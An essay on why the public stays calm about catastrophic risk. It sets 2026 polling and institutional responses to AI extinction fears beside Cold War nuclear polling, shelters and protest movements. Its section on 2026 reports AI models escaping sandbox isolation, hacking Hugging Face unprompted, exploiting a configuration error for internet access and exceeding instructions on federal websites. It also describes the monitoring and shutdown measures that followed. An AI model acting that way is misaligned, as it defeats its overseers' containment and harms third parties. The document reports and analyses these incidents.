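The people who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders did not seem to expect a rescue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said there was nothing he could do to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, said of politicians in Washington, "You're all just sitting there." Theusch sounds powerless and Stewart frustrated, but two interviews are not much evidence, since reporters choose whom they quote.

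None of these polls asked about background trust directly, but a pollster could easily ask how likely it is that someone would stop a dangerous AI system in time, and who that would be. If background trust keeps people calm, then among those who distrust every named institution, people who expect someone to stop the system should worry less than people who don't.

Better still, researchers could run an experiment in which they give a random half of participants an accurate account of who has the legal power to halt an AI company, then measure worry in both halves. People with background trust should be alarmed to learn how few such powers exist, while people who feel powerless should hardly react, because they already believed that nobody was in control. Without such a test, researchers can use background trust to explain why anyone who distrusts everyone is calm, which makes it nearly useless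 as an explanation.

Background trust in institutions can also make them less likely to act. Senior congressional staff told Punchbowl News in April that few voters would care about AI in November. Congress was taking voters' silence as a reason not to step in, even if they were quiet because they expected it to.

### What the companies did in 2026

Trust would have been justified only if institutions had shown that they could prevent a disaster and intended to. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, which had the year's most serious known incident and published a good deal about what it changed afterwards.

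In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it.

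OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run in which a model used tools. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These steps are useful signs of the company's intentions because they delayed training and took up computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening, not simply as a reaction to the breach.

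Commercial pressure on OpenAI was just as visible. The August statement warned that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "Critical" threshold. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. In the same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

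A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards.

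In the September incident, the isolation failed again, two months after the Hugging Face breach. This time the monitors detected it and the company stopped work, which is roughly what one would hope for after a near miss. This is decent evidence that OpenAI can catch its current models, but much weaker evidence that it could catch the superintelligence that worried Hubinger, which might be able to avoid detection.

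The public also had to rely on OpenAI for much of the story, and the accounts don't quite match. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. In November, OpenAI dated that decision five days earlier. The disclosure concerned other incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Transluce, an outside evaluator, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

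By November OpenAI had written stricter rules. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release. A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, would evaluate its models and monitoring on site. This somewhat reduces the need to rely on the company's word, although the assessors are there because OpenAI let them in.

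OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. EconoTimes reported that the company placed the model in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity and the "High" tier for AI self-improvement. Hubinger expected superintelligence to arrive through self-improvement, so the stricter rules had slowed OpenAI down but had not stopped it from pursuing that route.

A company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival, which is why the heads of several labs spoke in September of slowing together. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust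 law to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

By the end of November the labs were still discussing what a limit would measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) described a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for labs to agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure, though he offered to collaborate.

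### What governments did in 2026

OpenAI itself argued that the labs could not manage pacing alone and that governments would need to intervene to change their incentives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collected alarmed reactions from American politicians in the day and a half after Coxon resigned. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator better known for wanting to beat China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

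President Trump's position was less clear. In September he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). The guardrails he has in mind are presumably voluntary or narrow.

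In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to work together to keep it safe. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Still, the two governments had started talking about the danger, which matters because any limit on AI that leaves out either country would be hard to sustain.

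Other governments signed declarations, including a 21 September call by leaders from more than 20 countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). France did not sign that one, but seven weeks later it hosted the Paris Call, which a group of governments signed along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026) counted six states and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

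The Paris declaration contains one fairly concrete promise. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which is when the Hugging Face breach happened. Most of the other commitments are vague. Developers will support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that rarely lets evaluators in could keep this promise without changing anything. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, which means little in a country that has none. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

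Britain wants to go further and planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it will hold the presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named the plan the Manchester Compact. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), said the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. It is a proposal for 2027, and Burnham indicated that a dedicated British AI law should wait until countries had agreed on principles.

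Some binding rules on advanced AI exist, although critics sometimes say there are none. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. These assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released but only in some cases to models it uses internally, and both of the year's best-known escapes began inside the company before release.

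On 18 November EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped the company's test systems at least 80 times. He asked the court to order safeguards. Such an order would bind OpenAI whether or not it agreed, unlike anything in the Paris Call.

### Whether the record justifies trust

People who think the system is working can point to how much happened in half a year, almost all of it without precedent. A leading company stopped training twice and held back a finished model, rivals discussed limits, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed the danger in person.

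It is less clear that the warnings caused it. OpenAI's first pause came weeks before Coxon resigned, and its second followed an alert from its own monitors. Breaches seem to have changed the company's behavior more than predictions did, while the September warnings mostly produced statements from politicians and the labs. This matters for anyone relying on institutions to prevent extinction, because institutions can learn from the first serious breach only if people survive it.

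The other weakness is that almost every decision to stop was voluntary. OpenAI chose when to pause and, 11 days later, when to start again, and its competitors did not have to pause at all. An airline cannot decide for itself that a grounded aircraft is fit to fly, which is a large part of why passengers are right to trust airlines they know nothing about. The people best placed to judge the AI companies' safeguards, such as Coxon and Hubinger, had seen them from the inside and were not reassured.

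Hubinger's 10% estimate presumably already allows for whatever companies and governments would do to prevent the disaster. A person who accepts that figure but stays calm by lowering it to one in a thousand through trust alone must believe that institutions will stop 99 of every 100 catastrophes Hubinger expects them to miss. Nothing they did in 2026 supports that much confidence, though their actions do support some trust in OpenAI's ability to contain its current models, and perhaps a little hope that governments will agree on limits before they are needed.

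## Living with nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1991

For more than 40 years Americans heard that a nuclear war might kill them, and pollsters asked them about it throughout. Their answers cover far more time than the few months since Hubinger's warning, so they are better evidence of what breaks public calm and what restores it. The common claim that the public learned to live with the bomb fits the late 1960s and most of the 1970s, but not 1951, 1961 or 1982.

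### How many people expected a war

Between 1950 and 1965, Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether another world war was likely within five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprints the results. The share who said yes reached 76% in March 1951, during the Korean War, and fell to 19% by August 1959. It rose to 53% in September 1961, after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the two countries had clashed over Berlin. By April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, it had fallen to 24%.

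Gallup asked about a world war without specifying a nuclear one, but most people probably had a nuclear war in mind. According to a 1983 poll review by Kramer, Kalick and Milburn, cited by Fiske, 63% to 79% of Americans since 1946 had believed that any major war would be nuclear.

Disbelief cannot explain much of the calm in years when at least half the country expected a war. Growing used to the bomb does not explain it well either, because the share of people expecting war should then have kept slowly falling, as it did for most of the 1950s, but it nearly tripled in the two years after August 1959.

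People could expect a war without ranking it above other problems. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) gives the share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and 1965. In the table below, the 1980s figures for expectations of war come from *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, and those for the country's top problem come from *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, a compilation of polls.

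| Year | Expected a world war | Named war as the top problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 19–31% (within five years) | 64% |
| 1965 | 34% (within five years) | 16% |
| 1983 | 52% (at least an even chance within ten years) | 14% |
| 1989 | 29% (at least an even chance within ten years) | 1–2% |

In 1959, relatively few people expected a war, but nearly two-thirds called it the most urgent problem. In 1965, more people expected a war, but only a quarter as many called it the most urgent problem. That drop is large, though smaller differences would mean little because the questions and categories changed over the years.

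At the end of 1983, half the country thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, yet most people named something else as the top problem, usually unemployment. The voters of 2026 who expected AI to end humanity but named two other issues as their priorities were following the same pattern.

### Why few families built shelters

A family that feared nuclear war could build a fallout shelter, and in 1961 the government urged people to prepare. President Kennedy called for a national shelter programme on television in May and gave a more alarming speech during the Berlin confrontation that summer. Boyer describes many panicky requests for advice, which the government answered with 35 million copies of a booklet. The public had supported shelters in principle in 1960, when Gallup found that 72% favoured a law requiring every community to build public ones.

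Few families built their own fallout shelters. Popular histories often put the number at about 200,000 by 1965, or fewer than one for every 250 households. That figure is rough, but nearly all families went without a shelter even if the true number was several times higher. In January 1963, NORC asked Americans which of eight issues was the least important. According to Smith, 41% chose fallout shelters, far more than chose any other issue.

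Shelters are a better test than protests of how seriously people took the danger, because a shelter's benefits go to the family that builds it, which avoids Olson's collective action problem. If a person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they should pay $1,000 for a shelter that improves their chance of survival by just one in ten thousand. For someone who put the chance of war at 30%, the shelter would need only a 1 in 3,000 chance of saving them if war came. Families who refused must have thought shelters almost useless, had little wish to live through the aftermath, or failed to give the danger its proper weight.

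Many people thought they would die whatever they did. Fiske reports that about 70% rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor by 1983, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Hopelessness was therefore a weaker reason not to prepare in the 1950s, and trust in institutions probably mattered more. In a 1954 survey, 68% thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage.

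By the 1980s, people no longer trusted the military to protect them from a nuclear attack, but they still did not prepare for one. Trust can therefore explain the lack of shelters in the 1950s better than the lack of them later.

### What people did in October 1962

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba and warned of worldwide nuclear war. Many accounts of the following week describe something close to panic. One person remembered being moved into their parents' bedroom because it might be the family's last night alive.

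A survey taken at the time found much less disruption. NORC had interviewed people in a few small Illinois communities that spring, and between 27 October and 4 November it interviewed 547 of them again in two of those communities. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz 1963) covers these second interviews, and Smith reports the main results. In the previous week, 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout, up from 27% in the spring. But only 11.5% had changed anything they did because of Cuba, and 4% had done anything connected with safety or survival.

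Even their moods changed little. Symptoms of stress were about as common as in the spring, fewer people had thought about death, and the share who called themselves very happy rose from 23% to 28%. But 21% said they had drunk more than usual, while 4% said they had drunk less.

The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, the second day of interviewing, so many respondents were already relieved when they answered. People in small Illinois communities also had less reason to flee than people in Washington. But NORC asked about the past week, so anyone who had stocked a cellar or left town would presumably have remembered.

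Some of this calm may have come from trust in Kennedy. In a quick poll of people who had heard his speech, 84% approved of the naval blockade of Cuba, and his approval rating rose from 61% before the crisis to 74% afterwards. But leaders often gain support in a crisis, and people may back a president without feeling safer.

People took the danger into account when they judged policies. In September 1962, 51% of respondents thought sending American troops into Cuba would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Of these, 19% supported an invasion, compared with 36% of those who thought such a war unlikely. If people had been neglecting the danger, we would expect a smaller gap. Most people may have carried on as normal in October because an ordinary family could do very little in a week, not because they failed to see the danger.

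Fear of war faded quickly after the Cuban missile crisis. In April 1963 only 5% of people polled expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. People had taken comfort from the near miss, although it could just as well have frightened them.

### Fallout and the test-ban movement

The first large American protests of the period were against nuclear tests, which were already doing harm. In 1954 American tests brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen working 85 miles away. By the following year, more than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, which can cause bone cancer, began to appear in American wheat and milk.

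The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, began in 1957 with newspaper advertisements and famous supporters. One advertisement showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. By late 1959, Boyer reports, 77% of Americans wanted the temporary halt to nuclear testing to continue. In 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities.

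That was still fewer than one American in 3,000, though the women probably outnumbered those who walked out over AI in 50 cities in October 2026. They also had advantages that people worried about AI extinction mostly lack, though opponents of data centres have similar ones. Parents could picture the harm to their children, and campaigners could ask governments for one clear thing, to stop the tests.

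### Why the protests stopped after 1963

In September 1963, the Senate approved the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. In 1969, when Gallup asked people to name the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war.

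The arms race had not slowed. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five before, and both superpowers kept building more destructive weapons. Boyer noted that the Pentagon and its contractors had strong influence from the early 1950s on, so the idea that they had lulled the public could not explain why concern rose and fell. He preferred five other explanations, which began to apply at different times.

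| Explanation | When it took hold |
|---|---|
| People thought the risk had fallen | 1963, with the treaty and better relations with Moscow |
| The danger became less visible | 1963, when tests went underground |
| Hopes for nuclear power offset fear of the bomb | Mid-1960s |
| Nuclear strategy seemed reassuring, and too complex to debate | During the 1960s, especially from 1967 |
| Vietnam and the New Left absorbed activists | Mostly from 1965 |

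Eugene Rabinowitch, who had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons since the 1940s, wrote as early as January 1964 that Americans had lost interest. Only the first two explanations in the table fit that date well. The others may have prolonged the quiet, but most came too late to start it.

**Lower perceived risk.** In the polls in Smith, expectations of war had more than halved by April 1963, three months before negotiators agreed on the treaty. The treaty may have reassured people, but the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis is a likelier cause of this drop. In March 1966, however, 21% expected a world war within a year, about as many as in 1952. The rise from 5% in 1963 may be exaggerated, because the 1963 follow-up question went only to people who expected a war within five years. Still, a sizeable minority expected war during the quiet years and did not protest.

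The end of atmospheric testing seems to best explain why the protests stopped so suddenly. The test ban treaty removed the fallout that people had feared in their children's milk, but the missiles remained. Jerome Frank, a psychiatrist, wrote in 1967 that people scarcely thought of missiles because they could not see, feel, taste or smell them. People may also have grown used to the danger, as the financier Bernard Baruch had predicted in 1946, but habituation works slowly and the movement collapsed within months.

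Officials promised cheap power and medical wonders from nuclear energy, and Boyer thinks these hopes displaced people's darker images of it. This is the weakest of the five explanations, because no poll he cites shows such a shift and the publicity peaked after the public had already gone quiet.

**Deterrence.** In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained that nuclear weapons existed to stop the other side from using theirs, since any attacker would be destroyed in return. People who accepted this did not have to see more weapons as more danger. Even Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group that opposed most of what Washington did, had assumed in 1963 that the government's managers were too rational to let a nuclear war happen, which fits the trust explanation. Deterrence also made the subject harder to discuss. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau complained that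 the public lacked the knowledge to judge nuclear strategy, which may have left people feeling powerless rather than reassured.

The Vietnam War drew activists away from nuclear disarmament. By July 1966, disarmament was item nine on a SANE board agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Young radicals had little interest in reviving the cause. When they went to organise in poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

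If the Vietnam War had been the main obstacle to public concern about nuclear weapons, concern should have revived soon after the war ended. American troops left in 1973 and Saigon fell in 1975, yet writers were still complaining in 1976 that nobody talked about nuclear weapons. British protests against the bomb also faded in the mid-1960s as opposition to the war grew, although Britain had no troops in Vietnam. This suggests a competing cause can draw activists away even when their own country is not at war. But Britain had also signed the test-ban treaty, so the British case can't show whether the war or the treaty weakened the protests.

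There is less evidence about the quiet years than about the protests, because pollsters asked less about nuclear weapons once they had dropped out of the news. Boyer relies heavily on complaints by campaigners and columnists, who may have exaggerated how little other people cared.

### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist at Yale, explained differently why people seemed so calm. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, who deadened their feelings to carry on, a response he called psychic numbing. In the 1960s he argued that Americans were doing something similar about a war that had not happened. He thought people can usually accept their own deaths because they expect to live on in some sense through their children or their work. A nuclear war would destroy those too, so people avoid thinking about it.

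Numbed people can seem as unconcerned as people who neglect a danger, but they feel too much about it rather than too little, and suppress the feeling. Frightening films might therefore rouse a neglectful public but would push a numbed one further into denial, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned activists in 1986.

Some evidence does point to hidden fear. When a power failure darkened the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people quickly concluded that a nuclear war had begun. Psychotherapists also reported deep dread in some patients, but Fiske noted that those patients were not typical of the public. She added that researchers who worried about nuclear war themselves might overestimate how much others worried.

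Numbing is also hard to test. Severe stress among the people of Illinois in October 1962 would have been evidence of nuclear terror, but a believer in numbing can treat their steady mood as evidence of suppressed terror. Boyer objected on more historical grounds that a permanent psychological defence cannot explain why Americans protested in 1961, went quiet in 1964 and protested again in 1982.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article conceded that two recent reviews had found that scarier messages were generally more persuasive. It answered that most of the studies they covered dealt with matters such as smoking and tooth-brushing, where people began with little fear, and that researchers could not ethically terrify people to learn more. Its advice about frightening messages is therefore an informed guess.

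*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* describes research at the University of Connecticut in which arousing fear increased activism among women but decreased it among men. Denial affected whether people intended to act, as Lifton would expect, but so did their sense of power over political events.

Later researchers have not settled the matter. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 studies published since the Cold War, but many were one-off efforts with little connection to each other.

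Inaction over nuclear war also has a simpler explanation that doesn't assume hidden terror. Fiske pointed out that most people pay little attention to politics and rarely do more than vote, whatever the issue. On this view, inaction over nuclear war was ordinary political inaction, and it looks strange only because the stakes were so high. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske's 1987 review, again described how little most people felt or did about a war they thought would be horrific, and ended by contrasting them with activists and survivalists. Even the activists thought about nuclear war for only several minutes a day, according to her earlier review.

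### What active people believed

A 1983 study by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw is the main source of the contrast between activists, who thought people could prevent a nuclear war, and survivalists, who thought they could live through one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, activists also thought nuclear war was more likely than the public did and worried about it more. They blamed governments for the danger but felt that citizens had a moral duty to oppose it.

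Survivalists also thought war fairly likely, but they were not worried. They attributed the danger to historical forces that nobody controlled, and Fiske reports that they felt they had little influence over their lives in general.

Activists and other Americans both took the danger of nuclear war seriously. Only the activists worried much about it, but their belief that they could do something useful explains their action better than their worry does. Most other Americans thought they could neither prevent a nuclear war nor survive one, so they had little reason to act. This is good evidence that feeling powerless explains inaction, although people can feel powerless without being in despair.

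It is weaker evidence about what makes someone an activist, since taking part may itself create a sense of influence. Petitioners told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before, as if they were looking for reasons for what they had just done. If so, campaigners do not need to convince people that protest works before asking them to sign.

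### The freeze campaign

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* reports that the public had seen relations with Moscow worsen since the early 1970s, and officials in the Reagan administration talked openly about fighting a nuclear war. Campaigners proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was easy to explain and did not require either side to disarm first.

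On 12 June 1982, between about 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. That autumn, ten states held referendums on the freeze, and voters approved it in all of them except Arizona. The freeze offered voters only a lower chance of a future war, so these votes come close to testing whether people will act just to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Opposition to data centres could not test this, because it may also reflect concern about electricity bills.

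But the freeze votes were advisory and voters gave up nothing by casting them, so they resemble poll answers in some ways. Many people who supported a freeze also supported Ronald Reagan, who opposed it and won 49 states in 1984. A pollster quoted in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* said that evangelicals treated the freeze as a hypothetical question. They would welcome one if the Soviet Union agreed and allowed inspections, but did not expect it to.

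The nuclear freeze campaign drew its biggest crowd at a rally in June 1982, when few Americans considered war the country's top problem. *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country* puts the share who did at 3% in October 1982, compared with 61% for unemployment. The share for war reached 27% in January 1985. By then many campaigners had lost hope in the freeze, and some had become inactive again.

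Part of that rise may come from how the pollsters sorted the answers, because the January 1985 poll has no separate figure for other foreign affairs. Adding the two categories gives 5% in October 1982 and 22% in February 1984, so most of the increase was probably real. Falling unemployment also left more room for other worries.

Even a million marchers were less than half a percent of the population, so the rally does not contradict the poll. Its timing fits better with the idea that people fail to act because they feel powerless than with the idea that they act once an issue becomes salient enough. More people acted when they had a proposal that might succeed than when it had plainly stalled, even though concern was higher after it stalled.

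The most vivid event of these years, ABC's broadcast of the film *The Day After* in November 1983, barely showed up in the same polls. The share naming war as the top problem was 14% the month before and 11% three months later. The film prompted some people to call antinuclear groups, but Fiske found that they mostly wanted information rather than a way to join in.

### Why the fear ended

Concern then fell faster than it had risen. In April 1987, 23% of Americans still named war or international tensions as the top problem, but only 5% did in September 1988 and 1% in November 1989. The share who thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not also fell, from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989.

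Public fear of war fell too quickly after April 1987 for habituation to explain it. New worries may have played some part. By 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*, most Americans were worried that Japan had overtaken them as the leading economic power. Such worries could have made war a lower priority, but they don't explain why people also came to think it less likely.

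Better relations between the superpowers best fit the timing of the fall in fear. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in December 1987, between the April poll and the low figure of September 1988. By 1989 Americans thought tensions with the Soviet Union were at their lowest since the Cold War began. Fear had also fallen after the Cuban crisis ended peacefully, before there was any treaty, so treaties probably mattered mainly as signs that the two governments were getting along.

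The 1987 INF Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union with enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. People seem to have judged the danger by how likely leaders were to use the weapons rather than how many they had. That is reasonable if hostility is the main cause of nuclear war, but it overlooks the chance of accidental war, which good relations reduce but don't eliminate.

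## Whether calm about nuclear war was justified

Whether Americans' calm about nuclear war was justified depends on how likely a war was and on what they could have known about it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so those who never dug a shelter or joined a march were no worse off for it, but that outcome does not show they judged the danger well. Playing one round of Russian roulette is unwise even though the player has a five in six chance of surviving.

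### What 45 quiet years can show

In the 1940s many people feared that nuclear war would soon break out unless governments banned the bomb or put it under international control. Avey (2023) points out that no country has launched a nuclear strike since 1945, and that nuclear-armed states have very rarely fought each other at all. This is evidence, though weaker than it looks, that the danger was lower than people feared.

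The annual hazard is the chance of a nuclear war in a given year, if there has not been one already. If the hazard is a constant 1%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war is 99% for one year and 0.99^45, or about 64%, for 45 years.

| Annual hazard | Chance of 45 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 3% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

The years without nuclear war after 1945 are strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but they barely help distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Someone who thought those two equally likely in 1945 should have given 0.1% a probability of about 60% by 1990. The difference matters because an annual risk of 0.1% amounts to a 10% chance of nuclear war over a century, while 1% amounts to a 63% chance.

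In 1983 half of Americans saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, which implies a risk of about 7% a year or more. If the risk had been that high throughout the Cold War, the chance of avoiding a world war would have been only about 4%. Since no such war happened, many of these people probably overestimated the danger.

The hazard also varied from year to year. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) reports that Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even", but questions whether the threat was that serious. Suppose the chance was one in three, that any such war would have gone nuclear, and that the hazard in each of the other 44 years was 0.5%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all 45 years would still have been 53%, so even Kennedy's estimate is compatible with what happened.

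### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that a record without extinction shows anything, because people can only look back on a history they survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of an enormous eruption that its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving. About 500 planets have no eruption, and the inhabitants of another 50 survive one. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, one in 11 has had an eruption. If the survivors took that share as the chance of an eruption, they would put it at 9% rather than 50%. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with one in their past is PQ / (1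 − P + PQ).

This distortion is an observation selection effect, meaning that observers can see only evidence consistent with their own survival. When nobody can survive the disaster, Q is zero, and every surviving species finds no such disaster in its past, however dangerous its planet is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the absence of past disasters of this kind should give us no confidence that the risk is low.

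Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion, because survivors also know that they are alive, which is evidence that their planet is safe. Suppose half the planets have a 50% chance of an eruption in each era and half have a one in 11 chance. After ten eras, 43% of the safer planets would still have life, compared with 0.25% of the dangerous ones. Survivors should therefore start with odds of about 170 to 1 that their planet is one of the safer ones. Finding one eruption in the geological record would lower the odds to about 40 to 1. Treating the eruptions as tosses of a biased coin and ignoring survival would give exactly the same odds.

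Thomas also imagined a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could surely treat Earth's long survival as evidence that Earth is safe, and people on Earth have the same facts. Thomas expected some philosophers to resist one step, because they think the number of people who exist should affect how anyone reasons about chance. But the reply seems right, or at least its critics need to explain why the Martian and the human should disagree.

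For the Cold War the dispute matters little, because most nuclear wars would have left survivors who could see that the calm had been mistaken. At an annual risk of 1%, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 45 years is 36%. If humanity had a 95% chance of surviving such a war, 35% of surviving civilisations would have one in their past, which is almost the same share. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was low because 45 years is a short time, and the fact that only survivors can look back weakens it very little further.

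### The case that war was never close

The reasons no war came are more informative than the fact that none did. The American political scientist John Mueller, author of *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), thinks the superpowers were never close to one. His *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* gives four reasons, none of which depends on the bomb. Leaders remembered the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million people. The United States and the Soviet Union had won it and were fairly content with what they held. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. Both governments believed that a small clash could easily grow into another world war.

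Mueller compared a conventional world war and a nuclear one to jumping from the fifth floor and from the 50th. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both. Stalin also had reason to respect American power without a nuclear threat, since the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks during World War II.

In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) found the same caution during the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about the two world wars he had lived through, and Kennedy was deeply troubled by how Europe had stumbled into war in 1914. A year before the crisis, the strategist Thomas Schelling had run a war game for senior American officials. He introduced repeated provocations, but the players kept de-escalating and he could not get a war started.

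This is good evidence of what leaders wanted, but weaker evidence of what they would have done if missiles had seemed to be on their way and they had ten minutes to decide. Mueller answered that three Harvard analysts in the 1980s had struggled to imagine a plausible route to major war, even allowing for accidents. But many real accidents would have seemed implausible beforehand.

Believers in nuclear deterrence agree with Mueller that deliberate nuclear war is unlikely, but for a different reason. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that nuclear war is highly unlikely because everyone expects it to be so terrible. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* noted that nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb to see who is right. A citizen wondering whether to worry didn't need to know, because deliberate war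 was unlikely under either explanation. That reasoning doesn't cover accidental war, because deterrence kept thousands of weapons ready to fire at short notice.

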